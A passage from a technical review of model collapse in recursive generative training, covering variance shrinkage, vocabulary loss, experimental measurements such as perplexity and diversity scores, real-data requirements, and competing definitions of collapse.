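| 500 | 1 | 0.007 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1% |

An evaluator who averaged the variance of 100 runs after 100 rounds would get about 1, give or take 0.25, and might conclude that nothing was wrong. Comparing consecutive rounds wouldn't help much, since only about 52% of rounds lower the variance. The median variance and the average of its logarithm both show the collapse.

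Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove two results about this process that seem to contradict each other. If the true variance is σ², the expected squared error of the estimate after T rounds is

((1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1) × σ⁴,

which grows without limit. Yet the probability that the variance has fallen below any given positive threshold approaches 1. They simulated 10,000 runs with n = 100. The share with a variance of 0.05 or less rose from about 10% after 100 rounds to over 70% after 500. At that point the average squared error exceeded 12,000, but the largest variance exceeded 10,000, so a single run supplied about 10,000 of that average. The error therefore came mostly from a few runs that had spread too far, while most runs had lost their variety. Xu and colleagues argue that the probability matters more than the average, because a developer usually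 trains one line of models and not thousands.

If the mean is unknown too, the variance still shrinks to zero. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the probability that the standard deviation exceeds ε after k rounds is at most

(σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)),

where σ₀ is the starting value. For n = 100, this guarantees that at least 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 rounds. The logarithm calculation puts the true figure nearer 1,300. Either way, the time to collapse grows in proportion to n.

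They prove nearly the same bound, with 4n in place of 4n − 1, for an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −μ and μ, fitted by approximate maximum likelihood. The clusters keep equal weights by construction, but each narrows towards a point, as in model B on the ring. With the exact maximum-likelihood fit, the expected value of μ² + σ² never changes, so a score based on average squared values would again stay level when averaged over many runs.

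### Counting the words that survive

Words disappear in the same way. Suppose a model learns the frequency of each word from n words of text and writes n words at those frequencies, and the next model learns from those words. A word that is missing from one round can never return. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs λ times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least about 1 − exp(−λg), where g depends only on k and lies between 1/k and 3/k. The formula is nearly exact for rare words in a large text.

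| Occurrences in the original text | Survives 1 round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

A word that occurs n times in the original data has an even chance of surviving for a little under 3n generations. Adding up every word's survival probability gives the expected number of surviving words. Suresh and colleagues compared this prediction with the results of n-gram models, which choose each word based on the few words before it. They started with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and sampled a million tokens per generation. The theory covers only models that ignore context, but its bounds stayed close to the surviving share of the vocabulary even for models with longer contexts.

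The number of surviving words says nothing about misweighting, so a word that has fallen from 10% of the text to one occurrence still counts. Seddik and colleagues track the sum of squared token probabilities, which is the matching probability from the birthday test. If its starting value is S₀, its expected value after m rounds is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ × (1 − S₀).

With n = 1,000 and S₀ = 0.1, the sum of squared token probabilities reaches 0.67 after 1,000 rounds. Its reciprocal, an effective number of tokens, falls from 10 to about 1.5.

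Averaging can hide this collapse too. Every run ends with a single token, and the probability that a given token is the last one left equals its starting share. Suppose two tokens start with shares of 70% and 30%. After total collapse, about 70 of 100 runs produce only the first token and the rest produce only the second. A histogram that pooled all the runs would closely match the original distribution. Computing diversity within each run before averaging avoids this problem.

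### How experiments measured collapse

In the best-known experiment, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on WikiText-2. They had it continue every 64-token block of the training text and used the continuations to train the next generation. They repeated the whole chain with five random seeds.

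They used two fixed references, the original test text and the model trained on real text. They measured each generation's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, on the test text. The model trained on real text scored 34, and training on generated text added 20 to 28 points, an increase of about 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token in forward KL. They then used the model trained on real text to score samples from later generations. Over the generations, more samples were highly probable under that model, but a growing tail was extremely improbable.

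When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. That run also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. Some of the narrowing may come from the decoding method, beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that such methods overrepresent common text even if the model's probabilities are perfect. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyses the published curves and reports that perplexity rises sharply within one generation, then plateaus.

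Perplexity can also miss the loss of particular facts. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues therefore wrote five questions about each paragraph of the training text, each with a true and a false continuation, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. They added new real text at each of six stages while regenerating all the older text, so the share of real text fell from 100% to about 15%. Each batch of text had its own fixed test set. They also measured the time to failure, which is the number of rounds until a score dropped below a set threshold.

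Diversity scores can be high even when a model's output is incoherent. In *Break Step*, two of the three models that lost coherence, both small Qwen models, degenerated into word lists and switched languages. Their perplexity rose to 2.6 and 3.5 times its starting value, but a diversity score still rated them as diverse because every sample was different. A Vendi score also rates random noise as diverse.

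Bins that are too coarse can also hide a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on small pictures of clothing for six rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the reference data. Noise added to the generated data between rounds had pushed other items into the classifier's bag class and scattered real-looking bags away from the centre of their mode. Measuring both the whole class and its core, with each region fixed in advance, reveals this kind of loss. In the paper's main experiments, a chain of training rounds counts as failed if the core has less than half its reference share after the sixth round.

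Running many chains takes a lot of compute, so they also forecast the failure rate from single-generation fits. For nine of ten generators of two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, whose response to its training data changed from round to round.

### How much real data is enough

Most of the alarming results come from the "replace" design, in which each generation discards all earlier data. *Position*, the 2025 paper that catalogued definitions of model collapse, considers this unrealistic because earlier internet data remain available after a model is trained. In the "accumulate" design, generated data are added to the existing data, and earlier work found that the error stays bounded.

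*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives an exact condition for Gaussian estimates to converge to the true values in the accumulate design, when training does not distinguish real samples from generated ones. Each round contributes a product, the real share of its new batch times that batch's share of all data so far. The estimates converge exactly when these products sum to infinity over all rounds. Any fixed positive share of real data meets the condition. If all batches are the same size, a real share that falls as 1/ln t, where t is the round, also meets it, but one that falls as 1/√t does not.

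Convergence can still be very slow when most of each batch is generated. If 90% is generated, the squared error of the mean falls roughly as t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. If less than half is generated, the error falls as fast as it would with real data alone. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error never exceeds twice its initial value, but it never reaches zero. This counts as collapse if the definition requires only a lasting error, but not if it requires unlimited error.

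Other recent work is less optimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to avoid collapse, and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These claims do not directly contradict Turgeman and Tirer, whose theorem concerns the long-run limit for a simple Gaussian model and implies little about a neural network after five generations.

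### One phenomenon or several?

*Position* argues that "model collapse" names several different outcomes. Its eight definitions appear below, with the closest check for each.

| Definition of collapse | What to follow over generations |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises sharply, rises at all, or rises without limit (three definitions) | Held-out likelihood, over enough generations to see a plateau |
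| Variance falls towards zero | Spread within each run |
| Real modes vanish or merge | Counts in fixed bins |
| Rare data vanish | Survival of rare items |
| Samples appear that real data would not contain | Fidelity to the fixed reference |
| More training data help less than expected | Error at several training-set sizes |

Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined collapse differently. The first team trained an image GAN recursively on faces, and its FID doubled by the fifth model and then levelled off. That team counted any rise as collapse. The second team counted only error that grows without limit, so it took the curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

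*Position* also uses the Gaussian with unknown mean to show that two symptoms can have separate causes. The variance shrinks to zero, but the expected Wasserstein distance from the original grows without limit because the mean wanders. This growth appears only in the average over runs. Suresh and colleagues note that in any single run the mean settles, because its steps shrink along with the variance. For large n, half of all runs settle within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean. The example therefore separates two definitions of collapse, but it also shows again how a few extreme runs can dominate an average.

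The argument for treating collapse as a single phenomenon is that its early and late stages have a common cause. Shumailov and colleagues describe one process in which errors from finite samples, limited models and imperfect training compound over generations, removing rare data first and most of the variance later. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* adopts the same three sources of error. The word-survival results support this account, since a single resampling rule first removes rare words and eventually leaves only one word.

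The two sides also differ on how soon this matters. *Position* calculates that, in the simplest word model, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy. At the scale of the public internet, total collapse would take trillions of models, but rare words disappear long before that. Seddik and colleagues add that a language model learns a separate distribution for each context, often from few examples, so individual contexts can collapse fairly quickly. *Position* also expects rare data and some modes to be lost, though it leaves open how many and how fast.

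The symptoms have a common cause, but they often changed separately in the experiments above, so measuring one does not replace measuring the others. *Position* recommends reporting a "model collapse profile", which lists the ways in which a series of models got worse.
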